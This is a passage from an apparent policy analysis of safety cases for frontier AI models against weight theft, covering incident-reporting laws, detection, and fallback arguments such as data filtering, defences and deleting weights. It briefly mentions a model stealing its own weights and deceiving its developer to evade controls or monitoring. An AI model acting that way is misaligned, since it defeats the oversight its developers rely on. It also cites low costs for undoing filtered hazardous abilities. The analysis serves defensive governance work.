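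In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the reporting period begins when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", with no separate trigger for suspicion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But on a plain reading, the injury condition means that a theft that threatens lives but hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't trigger the 24-hour rule.

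A model that steals its own weights might be reportable sooner. SB 53 separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This provision doesn't require an injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York adopted the same definitions in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts that reasonably support that belief. Suspicion is therefore enough to start the deadline, but the developer has to suspect an injury as well as a theft. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), penalties for failing to report start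 at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations.

The act was originally broader. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was injured. According to the National Law Review, the version the governor first signed used the same test, again with a 72-hour deadline that a reasonable belief could trigger. Under that version, a developer with good evidence that someone had stolen the biology model would probably have had to report the theft even if nobody had yet been hurt.

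The EU code is the broadest of the three on theft, although it is voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and defines it to include unauthorised access, so a developer doesn't have to establish that the weights were copied out of its systems. The wording on suspicion is awkward for theft because it applies when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach, which suits a model that hacks something better than a model that someone steals. The five days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that suspected a break-in but hadn't confirmed it could argue that the period hadn't started. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, also considers the criteria for reporting serious incidents an open question.

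Another part of the code deals with suspicion more clearly. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification for accepting a model's risks. They must also update their report on the model if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that justification. A developer that listed theft as one of those conditions would have to revise its argument on reasonable suspicion of theft, even if it wasn't yet sure it had an incident to report.

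None of these duties helps with a theft that the developer doesn't know about. They could even slightly discourage a company from looking, since a theft it never finds creates no deadline. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but set no minimum standard for detection.

### Allowing for an unnoticed theft in the safety case

A safety case can state how good the developer's detection is in terms a reviewer can check, by naming the file, the route, the class of attacker and the delay. For example, it could state that in 30 staged thefts of the 8-bit file over the network by testers at OC3, staff noticed 27 within two weeks. A statement like "We monitor for unusual activity" gives no value for d. The safety case should also describe the theft that the developer would miss. If monitoring catches only transfers of at least 5 gigabytes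 a day, a thief who stays just below that rate needs over 200 days to copy a 1-terabyte model, so the developer must keep its logs for longer than 200 days.

The case also needs a period of validity, because small chances of unnoticed theft add up. If h is the yearly chance of theft and each year's detection chance is d, the chance that the weights are already gone after n years without alarms is

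1 − ((1 − h) / (1 − hd))ⁿ

With h at 2%, this passes the 2.6% maximum after about 3.3 years if d is 60%, and after about 1.6 years if d is 20%. The real period should be shorter, since the limit has to leave room for new thefts and recent ones may still be undetected. The EU code generally requires updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models, and those updates would be a convenient time to recalculate.

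Finally, the developer can write a second version of the risk estimate that assumes the weights have already been stolen, setting q to 1 and calculating the risk for each kind of thief. In the biology example, the risk ranges from 0.3% a year if a state keeps its copy private to 6% if the weights are public, compared with 0.1% if they are still secure. A reviewer can see from these figures how much the safety case depends on the weights staying secure, without having to agree on the chance of theft. The developer should prepare this version before training finishes, while it can still filter the training data, plant triggers or arrange for outside defences to be ready at launch.

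## What can still be argued when security falls short

Suppose the developer in the biology example finds it needs SL4 security, because a state might steal the model and let it spread, but has only reached SL3. The developer can no longer claim that the weights are secure against every relevant thief. It may still have good reasons to keep or offer the model, but each remaining argument replaces weight security with another premise, which needs its own evidence.

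### Claiming less

The developer can limit the claim to the attackers it can stop. It might have good evidence that no attacker in OC1 to OC3 will obtain a file in scope during 2027, but none about states. It should then state the remainder next to the claim. An invented version might read:

> We have no argument that a state would fail to steal this model. We estimate the yearly risk after such a theft at 0.3% if the state kept the copy private and up to 6% if the copy became public.

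If the security claim excludes some thieves, the safety argument needs another premise, which is that those thieves won't cause the harm because they won't try to steal the model, have no use for it, or won't share their copy. This premise concerns intentions, so attack tests can't check it, but people who have worked in intelligence could judge it. The approver can instead accept the risk from those thieves as an open one. In that case no premise replaces weight security, and someone has to be accountable for the decision.

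A safety argument that excludes some attackers has to justify excluding them. Anthropic gave two reasons when it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 must stop. It said the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have access to unguarded models, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. But theft can be less likely than a jailbreak and still be likely, and one employee who publishes the weights can give many people access.

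An agreement between developers or states could also justify a narrower claim. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The argument would then depend on the premise that members follow the rules, and inspectors would have to verify that they do.

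### Arguing that theft adds little

If open-weight models will soon have the same dangerous ability, theft only makes the harm happen sooner. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) made a version of this argument about hacking. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren agreed with the agencies that it was too late to keep such abilities from malicious users.

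In the running example, theft raises the yearly risk from 0.1% to 2%, or by 1.9 percentage points. If an open model catches up L months after the theft, the theft adds

1.9 × L / 12

percentage points in total. That is 0.63 points for a lag of four months and 1.1 for seven. Without an open equivalent, the theft would add 1.9 points every year.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The group combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test favours open models, because an open model counts as level if it wins in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated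 score raised the average lag to six months. A short lag favours the developer's argument, so a cautious safety case should use the longer figure.

Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A thief could also take a model before its launch. If the developer first uses it internally for three months, an early theft gives the thief those months as well.

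#### Different abilities, different lags

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks that test particular skills, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The network tests are closer to a real attack, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

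Later work doesn't show a clear trend towards shorter lags. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate, based on GLM-5.3, of a lag of six to seven months in hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against generalizing its results to other abilities. The lag for biology could be much longer if the companies that publish weights filter their training data. AISI also says its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An average lag is least reliable just after a jump, when a closed model may be most worth stealing.

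#### Why a short lag may not be enough

A few months can be long enough for serious harm. A pathogen attack two months after a theft would be just as deadly as one two years later. A thief who stole a model that automates AI research could use it to build a better one, and might still be ahead after open models had caught up with the stolen version.

Once an equivalent open model exists, anyone with the hardware can use it, which resembles a public leak. In the running example, the risk from public weights is 6% a year, 40 times the 0.15% limit. The developer could still claim that theft of its own model would add little risk, but not that the total risk is below the limit.

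A further problem arises if every developer relies on the argument. In a hypothetical case, five developers have equivalent models, and each has a 40% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 92%. If one developer made theft of its weights impossible, the chance would still be 87%, so each can truthfully say that its weak security adds only about five percentage points. But if all five did so, the chance would fall to zero.

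Anthropic's reports rate risk in two ways. In its February risk report, Anthropic defined marginal risk as what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It defined absolute risk as the level across the industry if all developers had models and practices like its own. A developer with weak security could have a low marginal risk because other developers' security is also weak, and still have a high absolute risk.

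Under its current policy, Anthropic will acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. If the absolute risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument from low marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make the argument public, but Anthropic still decides when they apply. GovAI similarly argues that earlier versions of the policy, which promised a pause with an exception based on what competitors did, would have given Anthropic an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even if it wasn't.

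Instead of relying on weight security, a developer can argue from the premise that an open model will have the same dangerous ability as its own model by a stated date, whatever the developer does. To check this, the developer can remove the refusals from the best open models, fine-tune them, and run the same biology tests on them as on its own model. Until an open model shows this ability, the premise is a forecast, so it needs an expiry date.

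### Making the weights less dangerous

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data makes a model less dangerous if its weights are stolen. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power for training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The safety argument then assumes that the relevant thieves can't restore the missing ability with the resources they have, and the evidence for that has weakened since 2025.

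*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights and were trained with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The paper also estimates that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

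Restoring the ability costs more in larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the most expensive case would cost about $16,000 to $26,000 for a model with one trillion weights. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes Maiwald and colleagues tested and to a different type of model. They also found that larger models needed more data to recover, which would raise the cost further. Still, the estimate is within the $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, and a criminal group could easily afford it.

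Data may be a bigger obstacle for a thief than computing power. The cost estimates leave out finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public. Laboratory methods for making a weapon should be harder to find. But a thief without the exact data may still make some progress. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of its lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations on one benchmark and 33% on another. Neither benchmark measures the ability to cause harm.

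A thief may not need to retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a thief with the right scientific papers could paste them in. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made this harder. But no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore have its testers combine these two attacks, with the same budget as the strongest relevant thief.

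Filtering can also help when the developer wants some customers to have the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A thief who took the weights would then have to steal the database too or find the information elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which concentrates the dangerous ability in a small part of the network during training so that the developer can remove that part. The developer could then run the reduced version on public servers and keep the full one at a few well-guarded sites. This would avoid the problem with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where every public server holds the weights of the less restricted product. The developer would still have to test how easily a thief could restore the missing part.

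### Strengthening defences before a theft

If the developer expects the weights to be stolen eventually, it can arrange stricter DNA screening and software repairs before the theft. The safety argument then assumes that these defences will be working before a thief uses the model and will be good enough to reduce r₁, the risk after a theft.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. A theft may leave them less time, because it could happen as soon as the weights exist. If the defences take six months to build and the 5% yearly chance of theft is spread evenly over the year, there is a 2.5% chance that the weights are stolen before the defences are ready.

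Some defenders are also slow to adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports critic Papadatos's objection that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. More hopefully, it also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

A published fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A developer that counts only the flaws it has helped to fix would overstate how much safer people are, so it should count how many machines have installed the fixes. For the biology example, it could place test orders with DNA companies and measure how many they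 stop.

Anthropic plans something similar for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. It intends to identify the most worrying routes to harm, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. That is a sensible start, but a safety case would need evidence that someone had acted on the recommendations and that the resulting defences worked.

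### Holding back or deleting models

The remaining options reduce what there is to steal. Suppose ten sites hold the weights and each has a 0.5% yearly chance of theft. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 4.9%. Cutting to three sites lowers it to 1.5%, within the 2.6% that the running example allows. This adds the premise that the remaining copies are the only ones and don't share a weakness, such as the same login system. The developer can check this by searching for unlisted copies and running attack tests that start from the shared systems. The main drawback is that three sites may not be able to serve all the developer's customers.

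Delaying a model removes the risk of weight theft only if the delay comes before training. The delay helps if the developer's security improves faster than attackers do, and if no competitor builds an equivalent model and has it stolen in the meantime. The developer can make the first condition checkable by deciding in advance which attack tests its defences must pass before training starts. It has little control over the second. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

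Anthropic's policy makes delay depend partly on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also allows for pauses in other circumstances but doesn't promise them, so a safety case can't rely on them.

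The developer can also delete a dangerous version of the model. If the yearly chance of theft is 5%, keeping a version for two months instead of a year reduces the chance to about 0.9%. The benefit depends on which version the developer deletes. Deleting a copy that lacks refusals achieves little if the final model remains, because a thief can easily remove the refusals from that model. If testers trained a version to have an ability the product lacks, deleting both that version and its training data could force a thief to repeat substantial work.

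A safety argument based on deleting the weights must instead assume that nobody took the file before its deletion and that no copy remains. The developer can search for the file's hash, look for versions with different hashes, destroy the keys to encrypted backups, and have outside evaluators confirm that they deleted their copies. None of these steps would reveal an earlier theft, so the risk estimate must still include the chance of one.
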